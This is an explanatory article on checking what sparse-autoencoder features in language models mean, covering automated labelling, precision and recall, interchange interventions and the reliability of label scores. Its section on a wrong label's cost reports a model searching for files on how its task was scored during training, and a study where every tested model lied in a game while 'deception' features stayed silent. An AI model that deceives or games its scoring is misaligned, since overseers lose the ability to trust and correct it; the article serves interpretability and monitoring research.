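# Checking what a neural network feature means without relying on a model's explanation

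## What features and labels are, and where a language model enters the checking

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) computes with long lists of unnamed numbers. Researchers therefore break these lists into smaller units, called features, and give each feature a label, which is a short description in ordinary words such as "Arabic script" or "deception".

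Language models write most labels today because there are too many features for people to label. One model looks at the evidence and writes the label, and another often grades it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this a "self-referential validation loop" in *DECODE*. They worry that no feature comes with a true description to check the label against. People can also test labels in other ways, some of which need no language model beyond the one under study.

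### Why researchers do not read the neurons one by one

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes an activation vector, a list of often several thousand numbers that holds the intermediate results for that position. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the vector builds up as each block of the network adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later blocks read. The subject model is the network whose vectors are being studied.

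The blocks contain neurons, each of which produces one number. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to label. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

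The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few of the things appear in any one piece of text.

Bricken and colleagues also give a small example in which a neuron acquires two meanings without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and receives four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs. The average loss, which is the penalty that training reduces, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is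 ln 2, or about 0.7. Because the second loss is lower, training favours the neuron with two meanings.

So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. A feature is a neuron or a direction in the subject model's activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. However, similar features do reappear in separately trained models, which they take as a hint that networks really do consist of features.

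### What a sparse autoencoder supplies

The most widely used tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here *b* is a constant offset. Each *dᵢ* is a decoder direction, the vector that feature *i* adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The number *fᵢ(x)* is the feature's activation, which is how much of that direction the SAE uses for *x*. To get the activations, the SAE multiplies *x* by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero.

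In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x), where *x̂* is the SAE's copy of *x*. The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises total activation. The constant λ sets the trade-off between an accurate copy and fewer active features. According to Kim and colleagues, typically less than 1% of the features are active on any one input.

The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors and tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons. Zhang and colleagues say a typical dictionary is 16 to 128 times the width of the subject model's vector.

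This procedure outputs only feature numbers and their strengths, with no concepts or words attached. For the token "derivative", the SAE might return feature 402 at strength 7.1, feature 9,911 at strength 2.3, and zero for all the rest (the numbers are invented). Someone then has to find out whether feature 402 has to do with calculus, finance, or words ending in "-ive".

### From a numbered direction to a label

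The usual way to find out what feature 402 means is to run a large amount of text through the subject model and record the feature's activation at every token. The passages with the highest activations are the feature's top-activating examples. A person reads them and writes down what they have in common. Kim and colleagues give two easy cases. A feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to represent mathematics, and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to represent typing errors.

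A person can do this in a few minutes per feature, but an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and studies that rely on manual inspection tend to stop at around a hundred. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that uses a language model instead. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) received 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens emphasised and their strengths listed, and wrote a label. A scorer model then received the label with other excerpts and had to pick out the ones on which the feature was active. This method is called automated interpretability, or autointerp, and they priced the labelling step at $200 per million features. Users commonly take such labels from public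 directories, where their reliability "remains an open concern", according to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026).

Some problems with labels start before any language model is involved. Top-activating examples show only a feature's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from these examples alone are often concise and accurate for them but fail to cover the rest of the feature's activity, while examples drawn evenly from all strengths sometimes led to labels too broad to mean anything. A feature in one of Anthropic's models is well known as the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. In the forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher whose own team trains SAEs objected that the name fits only very high activations, which the researcher estimated by eye from a graph to be less than 10% of the total. The same objection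 would apply if a person had chosen the name.

### Three ways to rely on a model

"Relying on a model's explanation" can mean several things, and a test that avoids one of them may well depend on another.

In the most familiar case, the one just described, another language model writes the label. This explainer sees text excerpts and how strongly the feature activated on them, and proposes what the excerpts have in common. It sees nothing else of the subject model's computation, so its label is a guess from a sample.

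Alternatively, researchers can train a copy of the subject model to take one of the subject model's activation vectors as input and produce a sentence describing it. A model used this way is called a verbalizer. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of an April 2026 safety report (a "system card"), using an earlier version of the same model as the verbalizer. The company warns that such descriptions "may confabulate" details, though it counts a concept that recurs across many tokens as solid evidence. A verbalizer usually describes the whole vector at one token, whereas a label is supposed to hold for one feature wherever it activates.

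People most easily overlook their dependence on a language model when it is used after the labeling step, to build the test items or judge the result. A researcher may write the label by hand and then ask a chatbot for two hundred sentences that fit it and two hundred that do not. Or the researcher may change a feature, collect the subject model's answers, and have a language model decide whether the answers became more deceptive. In both cases, the check still depends on a language model's judgment even though a person wrote the label.

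In practice, a single analysis can use models at several stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an analysis in which a trained network turned activations into text, an investigator based on Claude read that text alongside the transcript, and Claude sorted the findings into clusters. People then reviewed the clusters, which were the product of three successive rounds of model output.

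Still, dependence on a model comes in degrees, and even autointerp is less circular than it may sound. When the scorer guesses that a feature is active on a certain token, the researcher compares the guess with the feature's actual activation there. That activation comes from running the subject model and the SAE, so the language models that write the label and make the guesses cannot change it.

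In a model-free check, no language model writes the label, builds the test items or judges the result. The subject model and the SAE still run, because the test measures them. For the typing-error feature, a person could write the label "misspelled word", take text that wasn't used to choose the label, mark every word missing from an ordinary dictionary, and count how often the feature is active on marked and unmarked words. This check has faults, such as marking most surnames as misspelled, but anyone can inspect them.

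A check that uses no language model can still be weak, as when a person reads ten top-activating examples and accepts the label. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis. They class a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, no matter who selected them. To reach even moderate support on their scale, a label must lead to correct predictions on unseen text, both where the feature should activate and where it should not.

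### Four common kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence for a label are common. One is the autointerp score, which measures how well a scorer, given the label, can predict where the feature is active. A high score may not reflect the quality of the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that, on one public set of scoring runs, a rule that counts highlighted tokens without using the label got 97% balanced accuracy, while the language models got 84%.

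An activation map records which tokens a feature activates on and how strongly. For networks that handle images or proteins, it covers image regions or amino-acid residues instead. A person can read the map directly or compare it with human annotations. However, strong activation does not prove that the subject model depends on the feature, because a later layer may cancel it, as Zhang and colleagues note.

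Vocabulary projection multiplies a feature's direction by the subject model's output matrix to list the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. This requires no text and no second model, but it leaves out any effect the feature has through the layers between it and the output.

Steering means adding a feature, or holding it at a chosen value, while the subject model runs, and observing how the output changes. It is the only one of the four that intervenes in the computation, and researchers often use a language model to judge the resulting text.

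A feature can be hard to interpret from the text that activates it but easy to interpret from its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could find no simple description of the text that activates it. Someone who had read only the activating examples might have dismissed the feature as noise.

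### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its model deceives someone. It finds a feature labeled "deception" and flags every conversation in which that feature is strongly active. If the label is wrong, the alarm may be detecting something other than deception.

Anthropic ran a monitor of roughly this kind while training Claude Mythos Preview. It used SAE features for deception, reward hacking and other concepts, and flagged transcripts where a feature's peak activation fell in the 99th percentile relative to a reference set. Some flags were useful, such as when a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found them. Other flags appeared only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. A Claude-based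 pipeline filtered these out before people reviewed the most worrying cases. A label that is too generous in this way wastes reviewers' time, but a second filter can save most of it.

The opposite error, failing to flag a deceptive transcript, is worse because the transcript then never reaches a filter or a reviewer. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested for this error with a hidden-role party game in which a model must either reveal its allegiance and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a public collection of SAE features for Gemma, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the features the researchers expected to see, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. Llama 3.3 70B kept lying when they turned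 deception-labelled features down as far as the tool allowed, and also when they turned them up. Adjusting a banana-labelled feature with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool was able to change the model's behaviour.

DeLeeuw and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, and some models played only two rounds. They also leave open whether the labels are wrong or the SAE has no feature for strategic lying. A feature might also respond correctly to stories and news reports about deception, which is presumably where its top-activating examples came from, but have nothing to do with the model's own lies. A narrower label would then at least warn the company not to rely on that feature for detecting them. If the SAE has no feature for strategic lying, relabelling won't help, and the company needs a different detector.

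## What a label claims, and what would prove it wrong

Researchers have to decide what would count against a label before they check it, because a label that they can adjust after every bad result can never be proved wrong. For example, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that "deception" features stayed inactive while models lied in a party game. A defender of the labels could have replied, perhaps correctly, that the features were only about text describing deception.

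In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply criteria from the philosophy of science to explanations of neural networks. An explanation has to make predictions that could turn out false, and they prefer explanations that rule out more. For example, "colour words" rules out more than "descriptive language". They also want explanations to be hard to vary. They score an explanation by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting its complexity, and they call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. "Deception, except the model's own lies, plus some card games" may fit the observations better than "deception", but the complexity of each added clause is subtracted from its score.

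Testing a label means first writing down which inputs should activate the feature, which should not, and how altering the feature should affect the output.

### The input, use and output claims

A label such as "hair" can stand for three claims. The input claim is that the feature activates on hair and on nothing else. A mention of hair that doesn't activate the feature counts against this claim, and so does a passage about tax law that does. The use claim is that the subject model relies on the feature to handle the topic of hair, so removing the feature should make its answers about hair worse. The output claim is that increasing the feature's activation makes the model produce text about hair.

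Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. If a feature activates on every mention of hair and on nothing else, but no later layer uses it, only the input claim is true. The feature might instead respond to body parts in general, including skin and nails. If removing it makes the model answer questions about hair incorrectly, but turning it up produces text about bodies in general, only the use claim is true.

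The tokens that activate a feature can differ from the tokens it promotes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that, at moderate strength, makes the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. The tokens that activate it most strongly don't include the hair words it promotes. Another feature in the paper activates on the word "primary", but turning it up doesn't make the model produce "primary". At high strength, the model instead repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary".

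Arad and colleagues scored 100 features per layer in two sizes of Gemma 2 and found that features rarely scored high on both input and output. High input scores appeared mainly in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third. The scores are narrower than the claims about input and output, because both depend on the twenty tokens that vocabulary projection lists for a feature. Human ratings showed a similar split in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), where six graduate students judged labels separately for what activates a feature and for what the feature does to the output. Labels based on activating text did better on activation, and labels based on vocabulary projection did better on output effects.

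People often assume the use claim once they have evidence for the input claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and note that neuroscientists had to learn the same lesson. Researchers can read the category of an object someone is looking at from many parts of the person's visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

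In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the SAE features that best match a probe also affect the answers of Gemma 2 9B. The probe was a simple classifier that reads truth from activation vectors. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. They then ranked the features by how closely each decoder direction matched the probe, and again by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally large set taken only from the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

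Even the features that affected the model's answers may not deserve the label "truth". In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. The model relied on these features to say "True", but not necessarily to tell true statements from false ones. Hu and colleagues would describe this as the difference between a feature's causal relevance and its causal role.

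A feature's activations may not even predict the direction of its effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features and examined the cases where the output changed. Predictions from a linear probe got the direction of the change right in 17 to 35% of those cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in a feature, were right in 91 to 97%.

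The use claim does sometimes hold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A negative result is harder to interpret, because later parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing component. If removing the "hair" feature changes nothing, the model may still have been using it.

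### Treating a label as a set of strings

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the most explicit procedure for testing the input claim. It was written for neurons but works for any feature. The procedure treats a label as the set of all strings that fit it. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other phrasings. Since nobody can test an infinite set, the researcher picks a finite part of it, such as the four plain numbers, and adds strings that don't belong, such as "pizza" and "$5.75".

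The label is correct on this test set if the neuron activates on every string that belongs and on no others. It can go wrong in two ways. If the neuron is inactive on "2001", the label predicted an activation that didn't happen. If the neuron activates on "pizza", the label missed one that did. Two fractions keep track of these errors:

precision = (strings that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (all test strings that fit the label)

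recall = (strings that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (all test strings that activate the neuron)

Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both are high.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An image neuron activates on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four candidate labels get these results, with F1 worked out from the formula above:

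| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Someone who checks a label only against pictures that activate the neuron measures only recall, and can't tell whether the right label is "pet" or "animal". Reading the top-activating examples and finding that the label fits them all has this limitation.

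### Why ten samples miss the mistake

Huang and colleagues examined OpenAI's work from earlier in 2023, which had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 also scored each label on ten text excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. To expose the error, the test needs an excerpt that contains "2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", because that is what activates the neuron, so in practice "2001" has to turn up among the five random ones. If a fraction *p* of the corpus's excerpts contain it, the chance of at least one is

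1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the test has about a 0.5% chance of including it. Otherwise, the faulty label can get a perfect score. A test set built from the label itself would be half "2000" and half "2001", and the label's precision would be 0.5.

A better predictor than GPT-4 wouldn't help, because the fault is in the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this more generally by adding random items to correct labels, which made them too broad, and checking whether each metric's score fell. On real neurons, F1 fell in 99.8% of cases, but a correlation computed on half top-activating and half random examples fell in only 60%. The same correlation passed the test when computed on a uniform sample.

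### The audit of GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues then tested labels that looked reliable, drawing 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 (0.6%) with a score of at least 0.8. Mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to random neurons, so GPT-4's labels had captured something about the neurons. But mean precision was 0.64, so on average more than a third of the strings that fitted a label failed to activate the neuron. Mean recall was 0.50, so on average half of the activating strings didn't fit the label.

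The correlation between F1 and the original score was about −0.1. All 300 neurons had original scores at the top of the scale, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But within that range, a higher score was no extra reason to trust a label.

Some of the errors suggested a better label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on some days. It activated on days that followed the word "on", and also on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes", activated about as strongly on "drastic" and "major". More often, the unexpected activations had no clear connection to the label, as you would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

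These numbers describe one labelling method applied to the neurons of one old model, and they don't measure how well current explainers label SAE features. But a version of the test remains in use as the "input score" in *SAEExplainer* (2026), which passes generated examples through the subject model and measures the feature's activation.

### Who builds the test sentences

The audit itself relied on a model. For each label, GPT-3.5 generated twenty words or phrases that fit it and a sentence containing each one. To look for activations outside the label, the researchers searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether those tokens fit the label. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and dropped the faulty and ambiguous ones.

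GPT-3.5 did worst on labels about spelling, because it has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For these labels, the researchers used a regular expression, which is a pattern that a program matches against text. This method could cover more labels. A pattern or a short list is enough to find four-digit years, words beginning with "an" or the seven days of the week, and a program can then pull real sentences from a corpus instead of having a model write them. The pattern for years will also match "1500 metres", but that error is easy to see and fix. "Colour-related words" needs a longer list, and annotated databases can supply some of these lists. No pattern is adequate for "expressions of regret", so a person or a model has to judge.

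The audit's corpus search also guards against labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests built only from generated examples favour such labels, because the generator produces only some of the inputs that contain the concept. Examples generated from a narrow label will all activate the feature, but the test doesn't show what else activates it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied both kinds of test to the label "reasoning feature". They collected SAE features that activated more on worked-out reasoning than on ordinary web text, the same method several earlier studies had used to find such features. They first inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, a step that did not involve a language model. Across 22 combinations of model,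 layer and dataset, these few tokens were enough to make between 45% and 90% of the features measurably more active.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each of the remaining features responded to. It then wrote non-reasoning text that matched the guess, and paraphrased reasoning passages to keep the argument but change the wording. It had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each type. None of the 248 features tested this way kept the label "reasoning".

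The token test is the stronger evidence. In the second test, Gemini also made the final judgment on each feature, and a paraphrase that accidentally lost the reasoning would have counted against the label. Searching hard for counterexamples can show that they exist, but not how common they are in normal text, so a label could fail this test and still be right often enough to be useful.

### Swapping a value between two prompts

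Precision and recall concern the input claim only. For the use claim, Huang and colleagues turned to the interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the subject model on one prompt while giving a neuron the value it had on another. They explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is", for a neuron whose label is "years":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
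2. Start a run on "The year after 2023 is". Normally the model would answer "2024".
3. During this run, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else alone.
4. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should now be "2001". If it is still "2024", or something else entirely, the use claim has failed on this pair.

Repeating this over many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs where the model produces the predicted answer. No language model has to judge the answers, because the right answer is known in advance.

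The test is stricter than ablation. As *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) explains for attention heads (another type of component), damage after removing a component shows that the model depends on it, but not what information it carries. Many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering "2024", but very few would make it answer "2001" instead.

The year prompt was an illustration. The researchers' tasks included converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital and putting a verb in the past tense, all on inputs that GPT-2 XL got right. They also swapped whole groups of neurons, because they expected the information to be spread out. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those chosen by labels about numbers had somewhat more. Neurons chosen without labels, because their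 activations tracked the relevant tokens, had far more effect than those chosen by label or at random. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect.

They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. This is evidence against the claim that the model uses any single neuron as its label describes, but it doesn't prove that every label was wrong. A neuron might respond to years, as its label says, and be one of several hundred that the model uses together.

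On a later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), SAE features generally did no better than neurons, though they were supposed to be better units of analysis. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, where the model has to carry a one for "17+25=" but not for "30+47=". If certain features hold the carried digit, replacing their values on the first prompt with those from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, swapping selected SAE features produced the predicted answer in 55% of cases at the best layer, and swapping selected neurons did so in 58%. *MIB* describes these results as only faint signs of success.

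Interchange can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, even though the swapped value is natural in the prompt it came from. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states across a wide range of intervention methods. In such a state, the model can give the predicted answer by a route it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute in which one group showed that a swap can work through a normally dormant pathway and another questioned how often that happens in practice.

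### Whether ordinary language is precise enough

People often disagree about what fits a label, but all these tests assume that they agree. One of GPT-4's labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean Italian food, pizza toppings or both. Over 30% of the labels contained the words "related to". Even for "between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues had to decide whether the end years counted. They doubt that ordinary language is the right medium for labels and suggest that a programming language or another formal notation might be better.

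Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried a notation of this kind in *Semantic Regexes*. A label can specify an exact string, any form of a word, any member of a category, or a combination of these. For a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m.", the label is the category "time" followed by the exact string "p.m.". These labels were about as accurate as ordinary-language labels and more consistent. Given different samples of the same feature's activating text, the explainer wrote the identical label 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two ordinary-language methods. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants predicted a feature's behaviour at least as well with the new labels for nine of twelve features.

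But the notation is only as exact as its categories. Boggust and colleagues report a feature labeled "musician" that activates on names like "Taylor Swift", but the label wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it too. A program can match an exact string, but a person or a model has to decide what belongs to a category. In their pipeline, GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the labels.

A simpler way to address the doubt about language is to keep the ordinary words and publish the test set with them. The label "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" would come with lists of years that should and should not activate the feature. People could still disagree about whether a particular year belongs on a list. Huang and colleagues in effect already do this, since they replace each label with a finite set before they calculate anything.

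An F1 score depends on the test set as well as the label, so a different set may give a different score. If a "deception" label is meant to support an alarm for a model's own lies, its test set has to include transcripts in which the model was lying.

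## Labels written and scored by language models

An autointerp score depends on its test set too, but a program assembles these sets for thousands of features, and usually nobody reads them. The score therefore reflects how the program selects examples and the scoring model's ability, as well as the quality of the label.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, when they produced the GPT-2 XL labels that Huang and colleagues audited. Paulo and colleagues released their version for SAE features as a software library called Delphi. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features and their labels, scores labels with a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor.

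### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The scorer receives the label and a passage, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature activates at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, taken over all tokens of all test passages:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

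Here *aₜ* is the real activation at token *t*, *pₜ* is the predicted one, and a bar means an average. Suppose a feature's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A scorer that predicts 0, 2, 9 and 1 gets a correlation of 0.98. If it swaps the 2 and the 9, putting the highest prediction on the wrong token, the correlation drops to −0.16. The score depends on the pattern of the predictions and not their scale, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

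Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that it would cost $18,700 to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B. A faster variant costs $3,600, but it needs probabilities that the providers of the best closed models do not share. They also argue that a label should mainly separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, because an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text. Their two best-known tests, detection and fuzzing, require only yes-or-no answers and cost between $500 and $700 for the same number of features and passages with the same scorer.

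In detection, the scorer sees five whole passages at a time and decides whether each one fits the label. It doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature.

In fuzzing, the program marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. The marked tokens activate the feature in activating passages but not in the others. One example in the scorer's prompt pairs a label about positions in American football with a sentence about offensive line coaches, in which the words "about" and "men" are marked. The right answer is no, although the sentence is about football, because neither marked word names a position.

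The usual score for yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating items accepted + share of non-activating items rejected)

A fuzzing run on Neuronpedia may have 20 activating items and 5 non-activating ones. If the scorer accepts 16 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.70. A scorer that accepts everything gets 20 of the 25 items right, one more than the first scorer, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, the same as guessing.

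Paulo and colleagues report that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B for SAE features of Gemma 2 9B had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random labels scored 0.51 on both. They also had people rate how well 81 labels described particular passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the scores track human judgment to some extent.

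The three tests can give the same label different scores. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer correctly matched the label to a marked "is" or "is needed", but the label didn't help it classify whole passages without marks, since almost any passage contains such a verb. Another label, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could distinguish a marked web address from other marked text, but it could not predict which parts of the address activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

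Like GPT-4's original scoring, detection and fuzzing can also miss a faulty label, because random passages rarely contain the near misses that would expose it. This matters especially for SAE features, most of which are active on less than 0.1% of text. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing harder passages from features with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

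### Scoring the same feature again

A score that measures a property of a feature should stay roughly the same when researchers repeat the procedure with different excerpts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and used Gemini Flash for all the scoring. Each experiment changed one thing: the corpus, the random draw of ten excerpts from a feature's top hundred, the explainer model, or the wording of the label. Another experiment compared three SAE designs.

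They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on text that fits the label. For each score they calculated an intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score from run to run. An ICC near 0 means that two runs on the same feature differ about as much as runs on two different features. Estimates can come out slightly negative, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and then for Apertus:

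| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, but drawing different excerpts changed them so much that the scores hardly distinguished one feature from another. The choice of corpus also had a large effect. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because a feature for programming code should look different on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is weak.

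The rankings were no more stable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. A researcher who picks the top ten features for closer study might get a completely different ten by running the same program again.

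SAE design affected the scores much less than the excerpts or the corpus did. On Pythia, the random choice of excerpts accounted for at least half of the variance in simulation scores, and SAE design for less than 7%. SAE design accounted for the most variance in detection scores on Apertus, where van der Ben and colleagues report its share as 11% in their text and 15% in a table. The corpus accounted for about half of the variance in those scores. When a paper reports that a new kind of SAE has more interpretable features, the difference may therefore come from the excerpts or the corpus.

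Some of these numbers are stronger evidence than others. On Pythia, the average simulation score over roughly 240 features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Chance differences should nearly cancel out over so many features, so something else probably changed between the draws, and the paper doesn't explain what. Average purity also fell from 0.62 to 0.30. Detection gives stronger evidence, because its average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 while individual features' scores still changed. But each detection score used only about 20 passages, compared with 200 in most of Paulo and colleagues' experiments, and a larger test should give steadier scores. Fuzzing averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia, where 0.5 is chance, so the scorer did only slightly better than guessing.

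For one Pythia feature, five draws led to almost identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label hardly changed, most of this variation must have come from the test passages. Researchers therefore can't judge how stable the scores are by comparing labels. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new draws and reporting how much the scores and the top-ranked features change.

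Their study measures whether a score comes out the same each time (reliability), not whether it reflects how well the label describes the feature (validity). A score can be reliable without being valid, like the reading from a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too many.

### A rule that only counts marks

A flaw that affects every run equally adds no variance, so a reliability test can't reveal it. Chen looked for such flaws in how public pipelines build their test items, and from this developed the rule that counts marked tokens and ignores the label. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The scorers, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, compared with 0.969 for the counting rule.

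The rule works because the program marks activating and non-activating items differently. In an activating item, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that item. A non-activating item has no activations to measure, so the program marks a fixed number of tokens. This number is the average count of active tokens in the activating items, rounded up. The average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold.

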